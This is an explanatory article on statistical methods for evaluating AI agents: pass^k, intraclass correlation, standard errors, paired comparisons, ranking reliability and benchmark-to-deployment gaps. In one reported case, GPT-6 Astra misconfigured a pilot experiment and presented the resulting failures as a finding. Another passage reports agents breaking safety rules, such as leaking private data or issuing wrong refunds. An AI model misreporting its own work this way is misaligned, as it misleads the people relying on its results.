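An agent with a 95% chance of success on a task will pass all 20 trials about 36% of the time, and an agent with a 5% chance will fail all 20 equally often. "Always" and "never" in the table therefore describe only these 20 trials, and some of those labels would change in another 20. The simulated customer's wording also varies, so mixed results on a task may be partly due to how the customer phrased a reply.

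The pass^20 column needs a correction before anyone compares the models closely. Li and colleagues used the simpler method, which raises each task's success rate to the 20th power. They chose it because the counting formula gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes and so can't separate weak models on hard tasks. However, a task with 19 passes out of 20 then adds 0.36 of a task to the total, although the agent did fail it once. With 20 trials and k = 20, the counting formula gives simply the share of tasks that the model passed every time:

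| Model | Published pass^20 | Share of tasks always passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 22.0% | 16.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.9% | 7.5% |

Unlike the others, the published figure for Claude Opus 5 seems to come from the counting formula, because it is exactly 241/507. The six models stay in the same order, but the less consistent ones lose up to 6 points.

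### Training for consistency

Repeated trials can also show whether a new version of a model can do more tasks or does the same tasks more consistently. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further on similar tasks, with the benchmark's pass or fail verdict as the reward, and its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions, the difference in pass@5 was small enough to be chance, and at k = 20 the share of tasks passed at least once was almost the same. The estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose more. Training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do, without teaching it many new ones.

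Some tasks got worse despite the 9-point average gain. The trained model had a higher success rate on 291 tasks, a lower one on 126 and the same on 90. Only 164 of these changes, counting both gains and losses, were large enough to be unlikely to come from chance alone. A tester should check the tasks with the largest losses before replacing the old version.

### Intraclass correlation

Another way to describe consistency is to ask why the results of a benchmark vary at all. Some of the variation arises because some tasks are harder than others, and some because the agent gets different results on the same task. Mustahsan and colleagues measure the balance with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree:

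ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

The variance between tasks is how much the success rate differs from task to task, and the variance within tasks is how much results differ across repeated trials of the same task. Agent B's results depend only on the task, so its ICC is 1. Agent A has the same success rate on every task, so all of its variation comes from chance and its ICC is 0.

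The team tested models from 2025 on two benchmarks, with 64 trials per question in the main experiments. GAIA's validation set has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty. FRAMES questions require facts from several documents, and the team used a random sample of 50. The table compares GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The last column shows the expected flip rate between two runs, calculated from the published figures as twice the variance within tasks.

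| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% |
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| GAIA, level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% |
| GAIA, level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% |
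| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

A more accurate model can be less consistent across repeated runs. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o but less consistent, as measured by both ICC and flip rate.

On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o would change its result between two runs on about 9% of questions, and GPT-5 on about 19%. Mustahsan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that GPT-5 was much more reliable on these questions, because its ICC was twice as high. GPT-4o's ICC was low mainly because the questions were too hard for it. It failed almost every question almost every time, so its results varied little between questions, and the few lucky passes accounted for most of the total variation.

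The ICC therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the agent. If a tester adds 50 very easy tasks and 50 impossible ones to a benchmark, the variance between tasks goes up and the ICC usually rises, even though the agent behaves the same on the original tasks. The ICC is a good measure of how well a single trial separates the hard tasks in a set from the easy ones. It is a poor way to compare the consistency of agents with very different success rates, or of one agent on different benchmarks.

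The estimated ICC also depends on the number of trials. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, it was 0.43 with two trials per question and 0.30 with 64. With few trials, luck makes questions look more different from one another than they are. On the easier levels, the estimates settled after 8 to 16 trials. The model that judged the answers may also have added some variation, since the team did not test whether it gave the same verdict each time.

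Estimates of consistency can change when a tester repeats them. Sediqin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five trials at each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, which scores work as a pass, a partial success or a failure. The model passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 every time, and its score category changed between trials on 25% of the tasks. In a separate set of five trials per task, with the same settings and 50 of the same tasks, the category changed on 23 tasks (46%), compared with about 13 expected if the model had behaved as before. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so something in the model service or the environment may have changed between the two sets.

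The most useful result to publish is the number of successes and trials for each task. ThinkingBox's results for one model would fit in a list of 507 numbers from 0 to 20. A reader could use that list to calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to 20, the expected flip rate and the ICC, and to see which tasks the agent never passed.

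## Telling a real difference from noise

Readers who know how many trials an agent passed on each task can also work out how reliable its total score is. If one agent scores 62% and another 60%, the first may be better, it may have been lucky in its trials, or the benchmark may happen to contain more of the tasks it is good at. Whether the last possibility matters depends on what the reader wants to know.

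### The same tasks or new ones

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well an agent would do if it took the same test again, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on new tasks of the same kind. A team that repeats its own fixed tests after every software update needs benchmark accuracy, while a shop that wants to know how an agent will handle next month's refunds needs generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, points out that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

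The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error (SE), which is roughly how far a measured score typically falls from the true one. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For N tasks with m trials each,

SE² = B/N + W/(N × m)

where B is the variance between tasks and W is the average variance within a task, the two quantities in the intraclass correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this split for language-model tests in general. For new tasks, both terms count. For the same tasks again, only the second does.

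Take N = 500, B = 0.12 and W = 0.13. The two variances add up to 0.25, as they do for any agent that passes half of its trials. The standard errors in percentage points are:

| Trials per task | Same tasks again | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.5 |

Running each task twenty times costs twenty times as much as running it once, but only reduces the error for new tasks from 2.2 points to 1.6. Running 10,000 different tasks once each would take the same number of trials and reduce the error to 0.5 points.

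ThinkingBox has almost this design, with 507 tasks and 20 trials of each. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its 10,140 trials. Treating those trials as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points. But the model got the same result in all 20 trials on 347 tasks, so most of the variance in its results is between tasks. The counts that Li and colleagues published imply that the standard error for new tasks is between 1.7 and 2.0 points.

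To calculate W, a tester needs at least two trials per task. For a task with c passes in m trials, the variance within the task is c(m − c) / (m(m − 1)), and W is the average over all tasks. B is the variance of the tasks' pass rates minus W/m. Some testers estimate chance variation only from the spread of a few total scores, which is much less precise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) simulated 100 tasks with five runs and found that this estimate had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual tasks.

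Published error bars often show only how much scores would vary if the agents repeated the same tasks. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper because its intervals include the variation between runs but not the variation from the choice of tasks, of which there are fewer than 100. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs of each agent are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 for a 1-point improvement. This calculation also covers only variation between runs, so nine runs can confirm a lead on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified but cannot show that it would hold on other bug reports.

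Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem either. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it passes some questions every time and fails the others every time. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

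These formulas treat a benchmark's tasks as a random sample, but benchmark builders rarely choose tasks that way. None of the formulas accounts for tasks that differ in kind from the work the agent will do.

### Pairing the results

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores. A tester can remove much of this shared variation by subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error from the differences. Suppose two agents each attempt 445 tasks once:

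| | Agent B passes | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A passes** | 320 | 35 |
| **Agent A fails** | 23 | 67 |

Agent A passes 79.8% of a benchmark's 445 tasks and agent B passes 77.1%. They get the same result on 387 tasks, which don't help show which agent is better. Of the other 58, only A passed 35 and only B passed 23. If the agents were equally good, each of the 58 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. Testers usually call a difference significant if that probability is below 5%, so A's lead of 2.7 points is not significant.

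For a small difference between single runs, the standard error depends almost entirely on the flip rate f:

SE ≈ √(f/N) = √(0.13/445) ≈ 1.7 points

If the tester ignored the pairing and compared the two totals, the standard error would be 2.8 points. Reducing it to 1.7 would take about two and a half times as many tasks.

A test also has to be large enough to detect a real difference. The probability that it does so is its power, and 80% is a common target. Reaching that target requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 are needed for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 ensure that the result falls short only one time in five. With 445 tasks and a flip rate of 13%, the smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power is 4.8 points. Liu and Han used an exact version of the test and a flip rate of 14%, and got 5.2 points. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose runs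 disagreed on fewer tasks, they got 3.7 points.

Their set of 45 hard tasks is too small for the shortcut, which would give a detectable difference of 15 points. With a flip rate of 13%, the scores can't differ by more than 13 points. Two runs typically disagree on about six tasks, and all six must favour the same agent for the result to be significant, since five out of five would occur by chance 6% of the time. Liu and Han calculate that a true difference of 13 points would be detected only about half the time. At this flip rate, no difference on 45 tasks would be detected more than 62% of the time. Much larger gaps, such as 30 points, require more disagreements, so even a test this small can detect them.

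Readers of a leaderboard seldom have the results for each task, which they would need to calculate the standard error of a paired difference. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, for single trials, this error is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score, √(p(1 − p)/N). For GPT-6.2 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with a score (p) of 64% on 66 tasks (N), the formula gives 5.9 points. Even if repeated trials halved that, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3.1-point lead would be only about one standard error.

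### A lead that didn't last

A statistically significant result can still be due to chance. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of their three harnesses on the 445 scored tasks. The table gives the pass rates in percent.

| Harness | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 82.7 | 80.9 |
| OpenCode | 82.9 | 84.3 |

In the first run, the harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, and the difference was significant even after correcting for three comparisons. A team that did only the second run could have reported that OpenCode was better for this model. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant after the correction. OpenCode may still have a small advantage, since the 90% interval for the two runs is 0.4 to 3.2 points.

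### When repeated trials do help

Repetition helps much more in a paired comparison than in measuring one agent's score. Let D be the variance between tasks of the true difference between the agents, and W₁ and W₂ their variances within tasks. Then

SE² = D/N + (W₁ + W₂)/(N × m)

Two similar agents find the same tasks hard, so the difference between their scores can vary little across tasks even when each agent's scores vary widely. Wang found that in paired comparisons, which compare agents task by task, chance variation between repeated answers usually exceeds variation between tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with one answer per problem must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to show a significant difference. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

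The flip rates from Liu and Han's hard tasks suggest how much repetition would help with agents. With one trial per task, the flip rate between two agents is approximately D + W₁ + W₂, while the flip rate between two runs of one agent is 2W. Changing the harness and rerunning the same agent both flipped 13% of tasks, so D is close to zero for a change of harness. Changing the model flipped 26%, so about half of that variance comes from tasks on which one model is really better. If the same rates held on 445 tasks, the differences detectable four times in five would be, in points:

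| Trials per task for each agent | Change of harness | Change of model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 4.9 |

Rerunning existing tasks can therefore help a lot when a team is testing a new prompt or harness with the same model. If the team is comparing two different models, a few trials per task help somewhat, but after that it needs more tasks.

### Related tasks

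Suppose a benchmark's builders write 50 refund situations and make ten versions of each by changing the names and products. An agent that misunderstands one situation will probably fail most of its ten versions, so the 500 tasks provide less information than 500 unrelated ones. If results on versions of the same situation have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9. A standard error of 2.2 percentage points becomes 4.3, the same as for a benchmark with about 135 unrelated tasks.

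Clustered standard errors account for similar results among related questions by treating each group of questions as the unit. Miller calculated them for several language-model tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. It almost doubled on MGSM, where each question appears in several languages, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H. The size of the correction depends on how similar the results within a group are, so the tester has to calculate it for each benchmark.

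Agent benchmarks contain such groups too. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a test of configuring computer networks, many tasks share a template. Differences between tasks from the same template made up 33% to 86% of the variance in scores, depending on the agent, so another version of an old task adds information, though usually less than a new kind of task would. *WorkWorlds* (2026) scores several rubric criteria per task and treats each task as a group, because the criteria are related through a shared request and environment. It has only eight tasks, so it also repeats the analysis with each task left out in turn, to check whether the result depends on any one of them.

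The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. A computer draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It does this thousands of times. If tasks belong to groups, it should draw whole groups with all their trials.

### Many comparisons at once

At the usual 5% significance threshold, a comparison of two equally good agents will falsely show a difference one time in 20. A leaderboard of ten agents has 45 pairs, so about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten agents were equally good.

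Choosing the best of several attempts causes the same problem. Suppose a team tries ten prompts that work equally well, running each once on the 500 tasks from the first example. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 points on those tasks, so the best of the ten will be 2.5 points above the mean on average. The team should rerun the top-scoring prompt and report only the new score.

Holm's method, which Liu and Han used, makes the threshold stricter. The tester sorts the k results by their p-values (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large). The smallest must be below 0.05/k, the next below 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until one fails. With p-values of 0.008, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Only the first result counts as significant. The procedure stops at the second, which is above its limit, so the third doesn't count even though it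 is below its own.

Stricter thresholds make real differences harder to detect, so it helps to plan fewer comparisons. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) names two main hypotheses and treats everything else as secondary. Planning fewer comparisons is especially useful for small benchmarks. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), all six pairwise comparisons of four systems on τ²-bench have too little statistical power even before any correction.

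### Scores near 0% or 100%

The simple interval doesn't work when an agent passes or fails all or nearly all tasks. If it passes all 50 tasks, the estimated variance is zero, and the interval is 100% to 100%. If it passes 49, the interval is 94.1% to 101.9%. The bootstrap doesn't help with the perfect score, because any new set drawn from 50 passes also contains 50 passes.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For a pass rate p on N unrelated tasks with one trial each, and z = 1.96, its limits are

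(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

Wilson's 95% interval is 92.9% to 100% for 50 passes out of 50, and 89.5% to 99.6% for 49 passes. An agent with a perfect score on 50 tasks could therefore still have a failure rate of several percent, which could mean many wrong refunds in a busy shop. For paired differences between single runs, Liu and Han use Newcombe's interval, which builds on Wilson's.

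Low variance can also mislead when scores are at the extremes. Some templates in *NetConfArena* had no variation, often because every score was 0 or every score was 1.

### How much depends on the agent

Statisticians can also split the variation in a table of results into parts. They treat each result as the overall average plus four effects: how good the agent is, how hard the task is, how well this agent suits this task (the interaction), and chance. Srinivasan did this in *Deployment Decision Reliability* (August 2026). According to Liu and Han's summary, the agent explained less than 3% of the variance in outcomes, and the interaction explained 7% to 23%.

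Knowing which agent made an attempt helps little in predicting whether it passed. Agents also have different strengths, so a benchmark with a different mix of tasks may rank them differently. Rankings can still be useful because averaging over many tasks reduces the variation from other sources. Differences between agents account for a smaller share of the variation when the agents compared are close in ability.

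Suppose the agent accounts for 3% of the variance, the interaction for 15% and chance for 30%. The remaining 52% is task difficulty, which affects every agent and drops out of the ranking. The reliability of a ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the agent's share divided by that share plus whatever noise remains after averaging. With N tasks and one trial each, this is 3 / (3 + 45/N):

- 10 tasks: 0.40
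- 50 tasks: 0.77
- 500 tasks: 0.97.

Among a few leading agents with much closer scores, the agent's share might be only 0.3%. If the other shares stayed the same, reliability on 500 tasks would fall back to 0.77. A benchmark can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones and still rank the top five partly by chance.

Adding more tasks also can't correct for testing models in a narrow range of harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* covers 22 benchmarks from HAL and a second collection, the Harbor Index. Rankings of fixed model-harness combinations had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, while rankings of the models themselves, regardless of harness, had reliabilities of 0.148 to 0.841.

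The reason is another interaction. Let M be the variance between models, H the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better, and h the number of harnesses in the test. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of the model ranking can't exceed

M / (M + H/h)

If M and H are equal, the limit is 0.50 with one harness, 0.67 with two and 0.80 with four. HAL's benchmarks have only two or three harnesses each, and in the analysis's projection, adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

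Testers who want to rank models across many kinds of work can also spread their tasks over more benchmarks. In the same analysis, dividing the same number of tasks among nine benchmarks instead of using one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. A shop choosing an agent for refunds would gain little from this, because it doesn't need to know how the models do in programming contests.

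### Spending a fixed budget

A team that has 300 test tasks and can run up to 2,000 trials could compare its current agent with a new one as follows.

1. **Choose the comparison and the smallest difference that matters.** The shop wants to know about new tasks of the same kind, and would switch for an improvement of 5 points.
2. **Run a pilot to estimate the variation.** Two trials per agent on 50 random tasks use 200 trials. Suppose each agent has a flip rate of 16% between its own trials, and the two agents disagree on 20% of tasks. Then W₁ + W₂ is 0.16, and D is roughly 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04.
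3. **Compare ways to spend the rest.** With 900 trials left for each agent, the differences detectable four times in five are:

| Tasks | Trials per task for each agent | Same tasks again | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 3.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 300 | 3 | 3.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 900 | 1 | 3.7 points | 4.2 points |

4. **Check whether the test is worth running.** Three trials on each of the 300 tasks just reach the 5-point target. Pilot estimates are rough, so the shop should repeat the calculation with higher flip rates. If the target were 3 points, even 900 tasks would be too few, and the shop would need a larger budget.
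5. **Fix the number of trials and finish them all.** A tester who checks the results five times along the way, and stops at the first significant one, raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.
6. **Average the trials for each task, subtract, and report the interval.** If tasks belong to groups, the shop should use clustered standard errors.

If the shop had to write new tasks, it would also have to budget for writing them. When writing a task costs as much as q trials, running about √(q × W/B) trials per task gives the most precise measurement of one agent's score. With the variances from the first example and q = 10, that is about three. If the tasks already exist and cost nothing to add, it is better to run as many as possible once each, repeating only enough to estimate W.

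Suppose the new agent scores 4 points higher, with a standard error of 1.8. The interval extends from about 0.5 to 7.5 points, so the new agent is probably better, but its advantage may be well below the 5 points the shop wanted. If the interval were −1 to 6, the difference would not be significant, but the shop could not conclude that the agents were equally good, because a 5-point improvement would still be possible.

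## Using a score to decide on deployment

A confidence interval for new tasks covers only tasks of the same kind as those in the test. The shop's real customers may ask for other things, its tools may behave differently, and its managers may be stricter than the grader. A benchmark score is a good prediction of success in use only if the tasks, tools, users, permissions and standard of success are similar. For refunds, the differences might look like this:

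| | In the benchmark | In the shop | The score is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Half of the requests are disputed | One in ten is disputed | Too low |
| Tools | Order search always works | Search times out at busy hours | Too high |
| Users | A patient simulated customer with the right order number | People who mistype it or give up | Too high |
| Permissions | The agent can refund any amount | Refunds above $50 need approval | Hard to compare, since some requests now end with a person |
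| Standard of success | The database shows the right refund | The customer must also understand the reply | Too high |

A different mix of tasks is the easiest of these differences to correct for. Suppose an agent passes 80% of simple requests and 40% of disputed ones. On the benchmark, where half the requests are disputed, it scores 60%. With the shop's mix, where only 10% are disputed, it would score 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%, or 76%. The shop can calculate this only if the benchmark's published results are broken down by type of task. To correct for the other differences, it needs evidence from real work.

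### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

The best-measured difference is in what counts as success in coding. SWE-bench Verified counts a patch as successful if it passes the project's tests, but the maintainers of a real project also read each change and decide whether to merge it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches (PRs, or pull requests) by five AI models. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

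Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a merge rate of 34% would become 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the benchmark score and the lower merge rate from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests.

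The 68% comes from only 47 patches, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But even at 54%, the published averages imply a gap of about 16 points.

Some patches were rejected only for poor style, while others broke existing code or didn't fix the problem. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and it still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

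Newer benchmarks apply the stricter standard directly. According to AI Beat (2026), the company Cognition built FrontierCode with more than 20 maintainers, who wrote rubrics for whether they would merge a change. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), citing Anthropic's announcement, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the stricter standard may explain only part of the difference.

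### Tests on real office and freelance work

The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on jobs that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. Its October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

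The missing 35% could make the rest unreliable. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models. Someone who used the report without checking the setup would have drawn the wrong conclusion, however good the other sections were.

Epoch repeated the test in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees.

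In one case, success in Epoch's test did carry over to practical use. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step and has removed the task from the evaluation. The average score on the remaining tasks therefore understates how much of Epoch's work the models can do.

Agents score lower on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index contains paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the benchmark was released, the best agent did so on 2.5%. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the increase isn't due to the models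 alone.

### Agents with real users

Tests in production show how an agent does with a company's own users and tools. Unblocked, which runs an AI code reviewer, compared three models by the reactions developers left on review comments. The developers couldn't tell which model had written a comment.

| Model | Reviews | Comments per review | Share of reactions that were negative |
|---|---|---|---|
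| Claude Opus | 3,708 | 0.31 | Lowest |
| GLM 5.2 | 3,384 | 0.46 | Slightly higher |
| A GPT-based model | 722 | 0.85 | Much higher |

Unblocked's results for Opus and GLM agree with general benchmarks. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. But developers can react only to the comments a model makes, so a model that overlooks most bugs could still come first in Unblocked's comparison. A company also can't tell from a general score which model will annoy its users with weak comments.

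ClickHouse, a database company, tested 28 models on data-analysis questions, and the results partly matched the models' general scores. As those scores would suggest, no small or mid-sized model reached the top eleven. But some of the most advanced models also missed the top eleven, and a model with downloadable weights came first. Other companies can apply the same method to their own query traffic.

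The software company Funnel compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8 in an internal agent that answers questions about company data. Funnel assigned each new user task to one of the models at random, and that model stayed with the task to the end. Catovic (2026), in *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, gives the averages:

| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per model call | 7.8 | 18.1 |
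| Tool calls per task | 19 | 11 |

GLM was more than twice as fast as Opus per model call, but it made 66% more tool calls and took 14% longer per task. If each tool call needed one model call, GLM would have spent about 148 seconds per task on model calls and Opus about 199. GLM's extra time must therefore have come from running the tools or from model calls that didn't lead to a tool call.

In two runs, GLM repeated the same successful database query 113 and 254 times. In one run, the tool returned only a 20-row preview, and the model kept querying for more. Because every call succeeded, a monitor that counted only tool errors would have missed the problem. Funnel also found references to nonexistent tables in its saved instructions. Opus had usually worked around such faults, so they became a serious problem only when Funnel tried another model.

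Catovic doesn't report the number of tasks or how many each model completed, so the test can't show which model did better work. The two extreme runs may also have affected the averages. If GLM ran 100 tasks, including those two, the repeated queries alone would account for almost four of its 19 calls per task. Funnel kept using GLM and later moved to GLM-5.3.

A tester could have noticed GLM's habit before release by counting its tool calls. In coding tests by the web framework group Ruby on Rails (2026), GLM 5.3 ran the project's tests about 20 times per run, compared with three to six times for most models.

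### Princeton's reliability measures

The average success rate leaves out things a company needs to know, such as whether an agent can tell when it has failed. In the Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured four aspects of reliability with 12 metrics. They tested 15 models on GAIA and on the τ-bench airline tasks that have no known faults.

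| Aspect | What the team did | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Results, choice and order of actions, and resource use across the five runs |
| Robustness | Reworded the request, made tools fail, or changed field names and data formats | Accuracy with and without the change |
| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was | Stated confidence and actual success |
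| Safety | Had a judge model look for broken rules | How often agents broke rules, and how badly |

The score for consistency of results on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it passes all five, 0.36 if it passes four, and 0.04 if it passes three. It also scores 1 if it fails all five, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. With five runs, the score also slightly overstates consistency, because an agent that passes at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

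The main predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A failure with 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.81, and one with 60% confidence has an error of 0.36. Separate metrics measure calibration and discrimination. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of trials and always states a confidence of 70%. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which refunds to check. For that, the agent needs good discrimination, which means stating higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

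The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Out of 1,000 refunds, 100 minor violations and 25 severe ones would both give 0.975, although the shop might find the severe ones far worse. The team leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but serious harm.

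Over the 24 months of model releases in the study, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, but repeated runs still gave inconsistent results. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but got worse on GAIA for some of the newest models. Rewording a request without changing its meaning still lowered some models' scores, but most models handled tool failures and format changes well.

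The overall score rose slowly partly because of how the team calculates it. Tolerance of tool failures and of changed formats make up two ninths of the score, and most models were already near the maximum on both, so those parts had little room to improve. This doesn't explain the low consistency, which had plenty of room to improve. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness per benchmark, so the results may differ with other harnesses.

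The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all since replaced. ShellBench, the test of everyday tasks, gives some evidence of later models' consistency. GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three trials in 75.1% of cases and all three in 48.8%, so it passed some trials and failed others in about a quarter of cases. ShellBench has no comparable tests of reworded requests or stated confidence.

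On τ-bench, the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, but a shop that plans to automate refunds should still test separately for wrong amounts.

### Correct work that fails a safety check

ShellBench also checks whether an agent that did the work correctly broke a safety requirement, for instance by including private information in an email. Slightly more than half of its criteria concern safety. In the December version, Koc and colleagues report that 14,430 of 84,600 trials (17.1%) failed at least one safety criterion. Of the 40,871 trials that met every correctness criterion, 4,560 (11.2%) failed on safety and would have passed a test that graded only correctness.

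These percentages don't measure how often actual harm occurs, because an answer can fail a criterion just by leaving something out. In one task, 646 of 846 trials failed because the proposed plan didn't account for picking a child up from school, but no child was actually left waiting. The criteria also don't distinguish minor lapses from serious ones.

The judge model may also be too strict. When people checked a sample of its safety verdicts, they agreed with 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures. The share of all its failure verdicts that are correct could be anywhere from about 36% to 78%. The true rate of safety failures may therefore be well below 17.1%, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

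### A decision about 1,000 refunds a month

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a month and has tested two agents. The accurate agent gets 95% of requests right and the cautious one gets 90%. The cautious agent is better at noticing when something is wrong, and it then passes the request to staff before any money moves. It also passes on some requests that it would have handled correctly.

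The monthly cost is

1,000 × price per trial + reviews × cost per review + uncaught failures × cost per uncaught failure

The prices per trial below are ShellBench's estimates, $1.10 for GPT-6 Astra and $0.19 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The two models' pass rates on ShellBench were only 1.1 points apart. The other numbers are invented. A review costs $4 of staff time, including any correction, and an uncaught failure costs an average of $60 in lost money, extra work and lost business.

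| | Accurate agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 100 |
| Failures caught | 20 (40%) | 90 (90%) |
| Uncaught failures | 30 | 10 |
| Correct requests sent to staff | 19 (2% of 950) | 45 (5% of 900) |
| Total reviews | 39 | 135 |
| Cost of trials | $1,100 | $190 |
| Cost of reviews | $156 | $540 |
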